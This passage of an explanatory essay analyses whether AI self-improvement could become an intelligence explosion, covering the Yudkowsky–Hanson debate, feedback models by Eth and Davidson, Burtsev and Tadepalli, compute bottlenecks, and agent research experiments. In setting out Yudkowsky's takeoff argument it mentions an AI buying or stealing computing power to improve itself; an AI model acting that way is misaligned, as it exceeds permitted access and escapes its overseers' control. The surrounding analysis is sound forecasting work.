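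The formula can also underestimate the gains from AI. It counts only the time saved on work that researchers were already doing, but cheap AI labour can also do work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as repeating every experiment under fifty slightly different conditions. And if AI is better than people at some task, the research gets better as well as faster.

### The critical level

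Critics of the gradual view can accept the table and still argue that weak contributions don't compound. Their objection is that AI gives research only a modest, one-off speed-up until it passes some critical level, when it sets off a runaway process.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting uranium atoms. Enrico Fermi's team raised *k* by pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps. At each step, the neutron level rose and then steadied. Then Fermi had the rod pulled out another twelve inches, which brought *k* to 1.0006. This time the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

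Yudkowsky uses *k* as a metaphor for how much further improvement each improvement in AI makes possible, without claiming that AI must behave like uranium. If *k* is well below 1, progress fizzles out. If it is slightly above 1, growth speeds up gradually as AI takes on more of the economy's work. He attributes this view roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, who had not confirmed that this was fair. If *k* is well above 1 and each round is quick, the result is an explosion. In his reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that a loop with *k* at 0.999 behaves very differently from one at 1.001, so a mediocre self-improver could become a great one with hardly any change in its design.

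This mathematics is correct, but it also supports part of the gradual view. Suppose each improvement that people make enables AI to make *k* further improvements, which enable *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total comes to 1/(1 − *k*) for every improvement that people make. That is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Below the critical level, then, progress would eventually stop without people, but the loop already multiplies what they do. The neutron level in Chicago likewise rose with each step before the reaction could sustain itself.

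(The formula has the same form as the one for partial automation, but *f* and *k* are different quantities. AI might do 90% of the work in a field where good ideas are nearly exhausted, and each improvement would then bring very few others.)

Just above the critical level, the speed of growth depends on how long each round takes. In the Chicago pile, about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and the reaction could not grow without them. According to Yudkowsky, if *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. AI research has delays too. At a *k* of 1.001, the pace of improvement takes about 693 rounds to double. That would be more than 170 years if every round needed a three-month training run, or about two years if each round took a day because the AI was fixing software rather than training a successor.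 At a *k* of 1.1, the pace would double in about 22 months with three-month rounds, or in about a week with one-day rounds.

For a sudden takeoff, therefore, either *k* has to jump well past the critical level of 1, or the rounds have to be very short. Yudkowsky thought both could happen, because an AI could read its own code, experiment on copies of itself, and buy or steal more computing power without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. He also argued that the smooth economic growth of the past is a poor guide, because people have never been able to use the gains from science to make their brains bigger or faster.

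Hanson disputed this in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He pointed out that tools have always helped people make better tools. Sometimes a group of tools improves together especially quickly, but such bursts usually end soon, and he counted no more than three in human history that had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

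Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. The team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, long before most people had heard of them. Yet the tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

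Yudkowsky explained Engelbart's failure by what he called recursivity, the speed at which the output of a process becomes an input to it. A mouse only makes a programmer a little faster. On this explanation, AI could succeed where Engelbart failed because it does the work itself. This difference is real and has grown since 2008, but it doesn't answer the point about small insights. If AI improves through thousands of small insights, *k* will probably rise in small steps, and a company will spend some time with a loop that is useful but not explosive.

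In *Hard Takeoff*, one of his posts in the debate, Yudkowsky argued that a process that feeds back into itself should either die away or blow up. Growth would be gradual only if diminishing returns happened to balance the feedback almost exactly, which he thought unlikely. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had also said nobody could predict the course of a takeoff mathematically, so he could not call any particular course unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that it is easier to estimate how narrow a range of outcomes is than to predict the exact course. Even if he is right, his argument counts only against growth staying moderate indefinitely. The gradual view allows the loop to blow up eventually, as long as weaker systems have been speeding up research for years by then.

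In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano treated "make further AI progress, without human input" as a task like any other, at which AI will get steadily better. He argued that when AI takes over this work from people, it will be improving itself about as fast as they had been improving it. This follows if AI's contribution grows steadily, because it has to equal the human contribution before it can exceed it. Progress might speed up a great deal afterwards.

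The argument fails if AI's contribution jumps from well below the human one to well above it in a single step. AI took over coding at Anthropic gradually, over more than a year, but choosing questions and judging results might be different. If both depend on one general ability, as Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees suggests, AI could acquire them at about the same time. A laboratory that had gradually automated 90% of its work could then automate most of the rest at once. With enough computing power, its research would go almost directly from ten times the human pace to a hundred times.

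## The case that the strength of the feedback decides, not the level of the system

A self-improvement loop dies out or sustains itself depending on how much further improvement each improvement produces, much as the reaction in Fermi's pile depended on how many new neutrons each neutron produced. On a third view, the threshold is a level of feedback strength, which a loop can reach at almost any level of AI ability. AI that does half of a researcher's job might reach it in a young field full of easy discoveries, while AI that does the whole job might not reach it in a field where the good ideas are nearly exhausted.

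Someone who holds this view can agree with the threshold view that a sharp change may lie ahead, and with the gradual view that weaker systems speed up research before it. The disagreement is then about a number, the strength of the feedback. Since 2025, several groups have tried to identify what it depends on and to estimate it.

### Doublings that get shorter or longer

The usual starting point is Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They assume that AI can do all of AI research and that computing power stays fixed, so only software improves. More efficient software lets a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, so efficiency gains feed back into research.

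The central number in the model is *r*. Each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the work that has gone into the problem so far, brings *r* doublings of software efficiency. Suppose *r* is 2. A doubling of efficiency then takes a 1.41-fold increase in cumulative effort, so each doubling needs 1.41 times as much work as the one before it. That is the effect of ideas getting harder to find. But the workforce has doubled in the meantime, and 1.41 times the work at twice the speed takes 0.71 times as long. For any *r*, each doubling takes

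2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes 12 months and *r* is 2, the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the infinite series adds up to about 41 months. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs about 2.7 times as much work as the last, but the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before. If *r* is 1, the added work and the added workforce cancel out, and every doubling takes 12 months.

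| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Fifth doubling | First five doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 39 months | 119 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 8 months | 48 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3 months | 34 months |

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* adopts Ajeya Cotra's names for the two outcomes, "foom" when *r* is above 1 and "fizzle" when it is below 1. Nobody needs to believe that efficiency becomes infinite after 41 months, and Ord doubts that anyone working on such models does. People who work on them expect the model to fit for a while and then fail as the software nears some limit.

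Progress can be very fast at first even if it later fizzles, because full automation would immediately multiply the number of researchers. Suppose that makes research ten times as fast, so the first doubling of efficiency takes 1.2 months instead of 12. Even with *r* at 0.7, efficiency doubles almost eight times, over about two and a half years, before the pace falls back to one doubling every 12 months. So several years of progress could still happen in one year even if *r* is below 1 and the acceleration can't sustain itself.

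### While people still do part of the work

With partial automation, doubling AI's efficiency doubles only AI's part of the research effort. The loop sustains itself if

*r* × *s* > 1

where *s* is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more efficient. If AI's work and people's work are interchangeable, *s* is simply AI's share of the effort. With *r* at 2, the loop passes the threshold when AI supplies half of the effort, which is Bostrom's crossover. With *r* at 4, a quarter is enough. With *r* at 0.7, even full automation is not.

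This shows most clearly how the threshold can lie below human level or out of reach above it. But AI's share of the tasks can be a poor guide to *s*. In a laboratory where AI already does its share of the tasks almost instantly, *s* is close to zero until AI takes over another task. So a company can have very weak feedback even when its research has sped up a lot.

### Estimates of the return to research

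If software efficiency improves at a steady rate, *r* is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 15 September 2026) used round numbers to put *r* at about 1. Training efficiency had tripled every year, and the staff and chips of leading companies had each grown at roughly the same rate.

That puts it right at the threshold, but the inputs are uncertain. The estimates of yearly progress that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold, for training small models, to tenfold, for everything that goes into a finished system. If effort triples every year, *r* is about 0.4 for the lowest estimate and 2.1 for the highest. If effort only doubles, both figures rise by more than half.

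Eth and Davidson looked at several areas of machine learning and computer science, using the number of human researchers as a stand-in for effort. They found that efficiency had probably grown faster than effort, which would put *r* above 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, think that experts disagree about this because both the data and the models are flawed. For example, a count of papers or of one company's staff leaves out ideas that came from elsewhere. The past data also come from laboratories whose staff and chips grew together, whereas a software explosion would multiply the researchers without adding chips, which nobody has seen a laboratory do.

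### A reproduction number for AI

Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, gives the condition in a form that doesn't require full automation. Epidemiologists use a reproduction number to say how many new infections each infection causes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines one for improvements in AI:

*R* = *χa* / *σ*

Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI's research capability would raise research productivity if none of the benefit were lost. *χ* is the fraction of the benefit that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next system, and *σ* is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose one step up in capability could raise research productivity by 30%, half of this is lost along the way, and each step makes the next one 10% harder. Then *R* is 0.5 × 30 / 10, or 1.5, and improvements amplify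 from one generation of AI to the next. If AI does all of the research and nothing is lost, *R* equals Eth and Davidson's *r*.

Burtsev concludes that self-amplifying improvement starts when *R* rises above 1, "not when it reaches a particular level of intelligence". Human researchers can remain part of the loop. A better way of checking AI-written experiments would raise *χ* without any change in the AI itself, while a new type of model that opened up easy discoveries would lower *σ*. In the simplest version of the model, hiring people or buying chips doesn't raise *χ* or lower *σ*, so it makes progress faster but not more self-sustaining. A steep line on a capability index therefore doesn't show that *R* is above 1.

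In one of Burtsev's scenarios, *R* rises above the threshold of 1 and falls back below it before AI reaches human level. He places present AI at 0 on an arbitrary scale, general human-level AI at 0.5 and the limit of the current research approach at 1. By his formula, *R* starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 near 0.2 on the scale, and returns to 0.75 by human level because progress has by then used up many of the easy discoveries. The brief period above 1, together with the weaker feedback before and after it, brings human-level AI in 12.9 years instead of 24. In another scenario, with much stronger feedback, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in under half a year instead of 72 years. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the model, not as forecasts.

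Defenders of the threshold view can reply that although the formula has no term for human level, *a* and *χ* may both depend on ability. In the scenarios, *χ* does rise as AI becomes more capable. If most of the benefit is lost until AI can choose its own research questions, *R* might pass 1 only at human-level research ability. The model can't rule this out, because nobody has measured *a*, *χ* or *σ*. But under the model, defenders have to explain why *R* should pass 1 at that level and no other.

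Burtsev also extends the model to several companies that learn from one another. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.8 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Neither company could sustain the loop alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.2. An estimate of feedback inside one company could therefore be below 1 even if the figure for the industry is above 1.

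### The time it takes to go round

An improvement to AI doesn't help with research until it is part of a working system, and this delay limits how fast even strong feedback can act. In Burtsev's model, with *R* at 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the effect of an improvement can double no faster than about every ten months, however many people and chips a company adds.

Ord shows how much depends on this delay, which he calls the generation time, meaning the time it takes to go once round the loop. Eth and Davidson's formula treats improvement as continuous, so doublings can become arbitrarily short. In the example with *r* at 2, the tenth doubling takes about 16 days and the twentieth about 12 hours, but a full-scale training run takes three months or more. After about the fifth doubling, then, a company relying on full retraining could not keep pace with the formula unless a single run delivered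 several doublings.

The curve of AI's ability over time can get steeper because each round of improvement adds more or because each round takes less time. If every round takes at least a week, AI can go through only finitely many rounds before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so AI's ability is still finite on that date, even if the gain per round grows enormously. For the curve to become vertical, infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time. Rounds of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on fit, because they add up to one year. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total grows without limit. Ord proves that the curve becomes vertical exactly when the lengths of the rounds have a finite sum and the total improvement has no upper bound. If the rounds shrink fast enough, adding the same small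 amount each time is therefore enough to make the curve vertical.

He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get close to zero. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But this changes only a small part of what makes the system good at research, and the gains should soon run out if the model stays the same. Better pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, takes months. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Eth and Davidson answer that more efficient algorithms also shorten training runs and experiments, so progress might keep accelerating. They don't deny that this works only until the runs reach some minimum length.

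Once the rounds stop getting shorter, growth becomes exponential if each round still improves AI by a fixed percentage. Ord expects growth at the human pace, then a period of acceleration as machines take over and the rounds get shorter, then steady growth at a much higher machine pace, and finally a levelling-off.

This counts against a vertical rise much more than against an intelligence explosion. Ord points out that if AI made progress ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of it, with no change in the shape of the curve.

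### The sum for September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out which side of the threshold AI research is on now. They use the condition with *r* and *s*, but split *s* into two parts: how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve, and how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is kept by Epoch AI.

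1. Across past models, the index has risen by about 4.5 points for every doubling of the computing power used in training. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms is worth the same.
2. They take the return to research as 1, so doubling research effort doubles efficiency.
3. To keep itself going, a doubling of efficiency must therefore double research effort in turn. It brings 4.5 index points, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

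Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The loop would have been self-sustaining at Anthropic if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made the company's research about 15% more productive.

No study has measured the effect of a single point, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from the previous year and a half. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff who answered a survey about Claude Mythos Preview put their speed-up at about four times. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. On these figures, doubling the efficiency of AI raises research effort by a little under half, but research effort would have to double for the acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops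 are "not currently strong enough" for this, though the loops appear to be getting stronger.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gains, and getting through one's own tasks four times as fast doesn't necessarily produce four times as much research, because research also needs chips. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which is only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

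But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight of the 16 points, each of those would have added about 19%, above the 15% threshold. That threshold also assumes a return to research of 1. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%.

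So the calculation is decent evidence that feedback was not far above the threshold in September 2026, but poor evidence that it was far below. It also leaves out the extra income that more capable AI earns, which the company can spend on chips and data to improve AI further. The authors left this loop out mainly because it is slower, but including it would make the threshold easier to reach.

Even a perfect measurement of the feedback today would reveal little about where the process ends. Ord stresses that whether growth explodes depends on the feedback throughout the process, and a value above 1 today could fall below 1 next year, or the reverse. He adds that small differences near the threshold can change the outcome drastically, while measurements of AI capability are rough.

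### Why the feedback might stay weak

Some writers expect no intelligence explosion even after AI can do everything a researcher does. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that self-improving systems already surround us and don't explode. His main example is science. Its discoveries produce better tools and better-informed scientists, and the resources devoted to it have grown exponentially. Yet in his judgement it advances at a roughly steady pace, because each field exhausts its easier problems and coordination gets harder as more people join.

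The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) against the sustained acceleration that Good's and Chalmers's arguments depend on. He thinks they gave little evidence for such a strong claim, and that there are several good reasons to doubt it, including that ideas get harder to find.

The historical evidence for this is solid. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort. But this evidence shows that ideas get harder to find, which is already built into every model here. With *r* at 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 41% more work than the last, but progress still accelerates because each doubling also doubles the workforce when AI does the research. Ordinary science lacks this feedback, since doubling knowledge does not double the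 number of scientists. The record of science is thus compatible with an explosion once the researchers are software, although it gives no reason to expect one.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. Ord shows that this depends on the scale. Chess ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Progress that is linear in ratings is therefore exponential in strength, and neither scale is obviously the natural one. So the chess results are not evidence for or against diminishing returns.

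A more specific worry is that AI will run out of the improvements it is good at finding. Suppose training has two steps that each take half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, training would become only twice as efficient. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already uses 50% of its chips' capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which feedback is strong for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the part that limits further progress. They expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, as in making a model run faster, and smaller ones in designing new kinds of model.

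In Burtsev's terms, the lossy self-improvement that Nathan Lambert describes in the Interconnects essay would mean that *χ* stays low. This reasonably describes laboratories where people still have to check most of what AI produces. It is less clear that it will hold once AI reaches human-level research ability, because such an AI could do the checking too.

### Whether chips hold everything back

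Scarce computing power is probably the sceptics' most important reason, because it would apply however good the AI researchers were. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its models. Most of the rest went into experiments and other training whose results never reached a public product.

How much this matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, the two are complements, and a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve. If it is above 1, they are substitutes. Suppose researchers and chips contribute equally to a laboratory's work, and AI gives it a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips. In the standard formula, an elasticity of 0.5 makes research at most twice as fast.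 An elasticity of 1 makes it about 32 times as fast, and an elasticity of 2 about 266 times.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using the staff and computing power of four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They examined whether the companies shifted towards researchers or chips when one became cheaper relative to the other. In their basic model, the companies did so readily, and the two looked like substitutes. Their second model assumed that a useful experiment has to grow with the largest models of its day, and the same data then made the two look like strong complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

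Even the middle case, with an elasticity of 1, can bring *r* below 1. If researchers account for a third of research effort and chips for the rest, doubling the researchers raises total effort by only 26%. The feedback is then a third as strong as it would be without the bottleneck, so an *r* of 2 would become about 0.7. Ho and Whitfill make a correction of about this size and get an *r* below 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of about a third for the researchers' share. Newman's figure of 18% for the share of staff in training costs would weaken the feedback further.

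Eth and Davidson reply that better software also lets a company do more with the same chips. If an algorithm needs half the computing power to reach the same result, the company can run twice as many experiments of that kind. This reply is good for experiments on models of a fixed size, but weaker if the experiments that matter are always near the current frontier, since every gain in efficiency moves the frontier up. Better researchers might also learn more from each experiment, but nobody knows how much more.

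A related problem is that many past improvements in algorithms have helped mainly at large scale. If that is inherent to algorithms, Cunningham and colleagues explain, automated researchers could produce many excellent ideas that are no use until someone builds enough chips to run them. The pattern might instead reflect what people looked for. Companies whose chips multiplied every year had every reason to seek methods that work well on more chips rather than on the same number. Researchers with a fixed supply might find plenty of methods that don't need more chips.

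The shortage may not last. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe two more feedback loops, one in which AI improves chip technology and another in which it automates chip production. Either could cause an intelligence explosion even if software improvements alone could not. But factories take years to build, so an explosion that had to wait for them would begin more slowly and with more warning.

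Experiments could settle much of this dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, and compare what the teams achieve. Since that would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Whether data runs short

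AI might also lack good training data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as better filtering of the text that models first train on or better exercises for later stages of training. If he is right, part of the past improvement will not recur, because filtering out bad text helps only once. But other research they cite finds that better algorithms have mostly let models learn more from the same data. If so, data shortages would matter less as algorithms improved.

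AI can make some of its own training data. It can write exercises in mathematics and programming, attempt them, and learn from the attempts that pass an automatic check. It may also help design the practice environments for training later models, a task developers are only beginning to do well. In these areas, the supply of data could grow with AI's ability and become part of the feedback loop.

The feedback loop works best where results can be checked. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training on answers that a computer can verify, and that progress may level off where answers can't be verified. Chollet objects more generally that intelligence develops through dealing with a particular environment and can't outgrow it by thinking alone. The environment of AI research is largely code and test scores, which favours the loop. But the value of a research direction may not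 be clear for a year. A system that learned only from quick checks could become excellent at making training cheaper but remain mediocre at deciding what to train. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, acceleration is more likely to be confined to such narrow abilities than to be broad. They add that a narrow system optimized for better scores might find a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which could remove the data shortage.

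## Whether weaker systems can do the research that matters

When Eth and Davidson ask whether a software explosion would sustain itself, they count a doubling of efficiency as a doubling of the research workforce. This treats researchers as interchangeable, so if an AI system does a tenth as much research as a good human, ten copies of it would do as much as that human.

The standard model adds all research effort into one quantity. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this is implausible for AI research. His example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Under the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. But adding students doesn't get a task done if it is beyond every one of them.

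His own model divides AI research into many tasks, some that AI can do and some that only people can do. Research needs all of them, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. AI progress feeds back into research through capability, which is the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work a given stock of chips gets done on those tasks.

Neither channel is enough alone. Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 900. If only capability improves, the chips do the same amount of work spread over more tasks, so the laboratory never gets beyond the equivalent of 1,000 researchers. If only efficiency improves, the automated tasks become almost free and people hold up the rest. However many chips it has, the laboratory then produces at most

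(1/(1 − *α*))^(1/(1 − *σ*))

times what its people would produce without AI. Here *α* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When *σ* is 0, this is the multiplier for partial automation, which gives a limit of 2 when AI can do half of the tasks. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 5.9.

An explosion requires both channels to improve fast enough. For efficiency, *r* must exceed 1, which is Eth and Davidson's condition. For capability, each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double the limit that the human tasks impose.

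Neither condition requires full automation. In this model, AI's share of the tasks approaches 100% without reaching it, and an explosion can still happen because the human share keeps shrinking. This counts against the threshold view, since an explosion would not have to wait for a system that can do the whole job. However, the model assumes that the human share shrinks at a steady rate as AI advances. The conclusion would fail if AI never learned some essential task.

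### From task lengths to automated work

Nobody outside the AI companies has a list of which research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but has published only the totals. Tadepalli therefore estimates the automated share from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Since 2023, the horizon of the best systems has doubled about every 131 days.

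He converts task lengths into shares of work by assuming that a system can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. He then fits a curve to the human completion times of 96 METR tasks to estimate how much of the work is in long tasks. On this curve, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. If people were doing half of the work, one doubling would leave them with 20% and two with 8%. He separates out the growth in horizons that comes from better software, which he puts at just under half, because more chips would not be available in a pure software explosion.

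On his central figures, each doubling of research effort brings 3.45 doublings of the limit set by human tasks but only 1.07 doublings of efficiency. Both numbers exceed 1, though the efficiency figure only barely does. He also drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges in the published evidence, and 49% of them produced an explosion. He warns that this isn't the probability that an explosion will happen. None of the combinations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Efficiency was the weaker channel in 80% of all combinations.

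If this is right, the range of tasks that AI can do is already growing fast enough, and the main doubt is whether there are enough chips to run the automated researchers needed. On the threshold view, the range of tasks is the main constraint instead. But the estimate assumes that length is what makes research tasks hard for AI. An experienced researcher may choose next month's question in an afternoon and take a week to write the code that answers it, yet AI may be able to write the code before it can choose the question. The human share of the work would then stop shrinking once only short tasks that need judgement were left.

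The freshman problem also arises within each task, as Tadepalli acknowledges. His model treats doing a task outstandingly well as equivalent to doing it adequately at lower cost. This is reasonable for coding, where automatic tests can pick out the best of many attempts. But twenty mostly mediocre research proposals are worth much less unless somebody can pick out the good one. Whether many weak researchers can replace a strong one therefore depends a great deal on how easily their work can be checked.

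### Work that a computer can check

Developers of self-improving systems have mostly chosen work that a machine can check. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveys 45 such systems and finds that 69% of them improve against a target of this kind, such as a test suite or a list of exact answers.

Shortening the training of a small language model is a typical case. An agent can try many settings, and it is scored on how quickly the model reaches a fixed level of quality. Agents from the company Prime Intellect have already beaten a human baseline at a task like this. OpenAI used a similar task in assessing GPT-6.2. In the system card of 17 November 2026, it rates Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework set this level at roughly the benefit of giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Such an assistant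 would help a lot, but with research that someone else directs.

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a broader job. Ten agents, each running on a different leading model, started from the same NVIDIA base model, which was trained on text but could not yet act as an assistant. They had up to six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 for running their own models. They chose the data, the training methods and the final version themselves, without being told which benchmarks would count.

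All ten agents produced a working assistant. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's finished version across 12 benchmarks. The others closed between 32% and 57%. When people compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, they preferred NVIDIA's model to Astra's, but the two were level after Huang and colleagues adjusted for the length and formatting of the answers.

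The agents got this far with standard methods. All of them trained on public collections of instructions and answers, and six then trained on public records of which answers people prefer. They spent much of their time on memory errors, full disks and queues for chips, and mostly dealt with these by themselves.

More computing power did not compensate for worse decisions. Among the ten agents, GPU hours had no clear relation to benchmark progress or human ratings. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, when its model had answered 59 of the 60 questions on a test the agent had written. It had used only 19 of its 1,000 GPU hours, but people still preferred its model to two others whose agents had each used about 1,000.

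### Two papers and two rejections

In *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA had already shown that the job could be done and roughly how. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions whose answers nobody had published. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike the data it was prepared for.

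An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a one-day extension. It had $3,000 to run the model, more credit for GPUs, and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers had set the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and they then graded the results as conference reviewers.

The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the paper on tables got a 1. David Africa, who reviewed the first, called the choice of methods "bizarre" and objected that the personality traits looked hand-picked. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, said that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no such signal could work, which he called "a huge leap". Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow.

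The agents did better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to step in only for logistics, a bug in the agent software and a request for a clearer rewrite. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' ideas were not the main problem either, as both reviewers noticed that the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-made or synthetic datasets, got poor results and dropped them. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both ended with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

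The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and these AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning the study. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, companies could train agents on the reviewers' verdicts, and open-ended research would become more like the work that computers can check. Two bad papers aren't enough to show whether AI reviewers can do this, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about both.

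Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways on one of the questions, so the result doesn't depend on a single model. But companies have released stronger models since. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the experiment, Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on recursive self-improvement, which could have influenced the study. They expect rapid gains on checkable work, such as making AI systems more efficient, but not broad self-improvement.

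That concession is larger than it seems, because Tadepalli thinks efficiency is the channel most likely to hold back an explosion, and agents are already strongest there. If he is right, agents with poor judgement about open-ended questions could still be working on the main bottleneck.

### Measuring judgement

We can't tell from a paper's rejection how much of the failure came from poor experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of judgement separately. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and tests the last two.

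The model under test describes an experiment, a second AI system writes the code and runs it, and the first model reads the report and decides what to try next. This continues for up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the tasks under the same conditions, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. The experts and the models all use the same second system, so coding skill makes no difference.

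The score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a result and the model needs 10, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 2.3, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay.

So AI now designs experiments at least as well as good human researchers when someone else sets the problem and a quick test shows whether each attempt is better. The quick test matters. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method, so the model had to work out what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. In the records they read, models were also worse than the experts at recognising when a result was due to luck. The strongest experts first measured how much a result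 varied between identical runs and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

None of the 540 classified submissions contained a component new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The human experts invented nothing either; 72% of their submissions combined known methods, and most of the rest followed an existing recipe. Forty hours of work on one chip may be a poor setting for invention.

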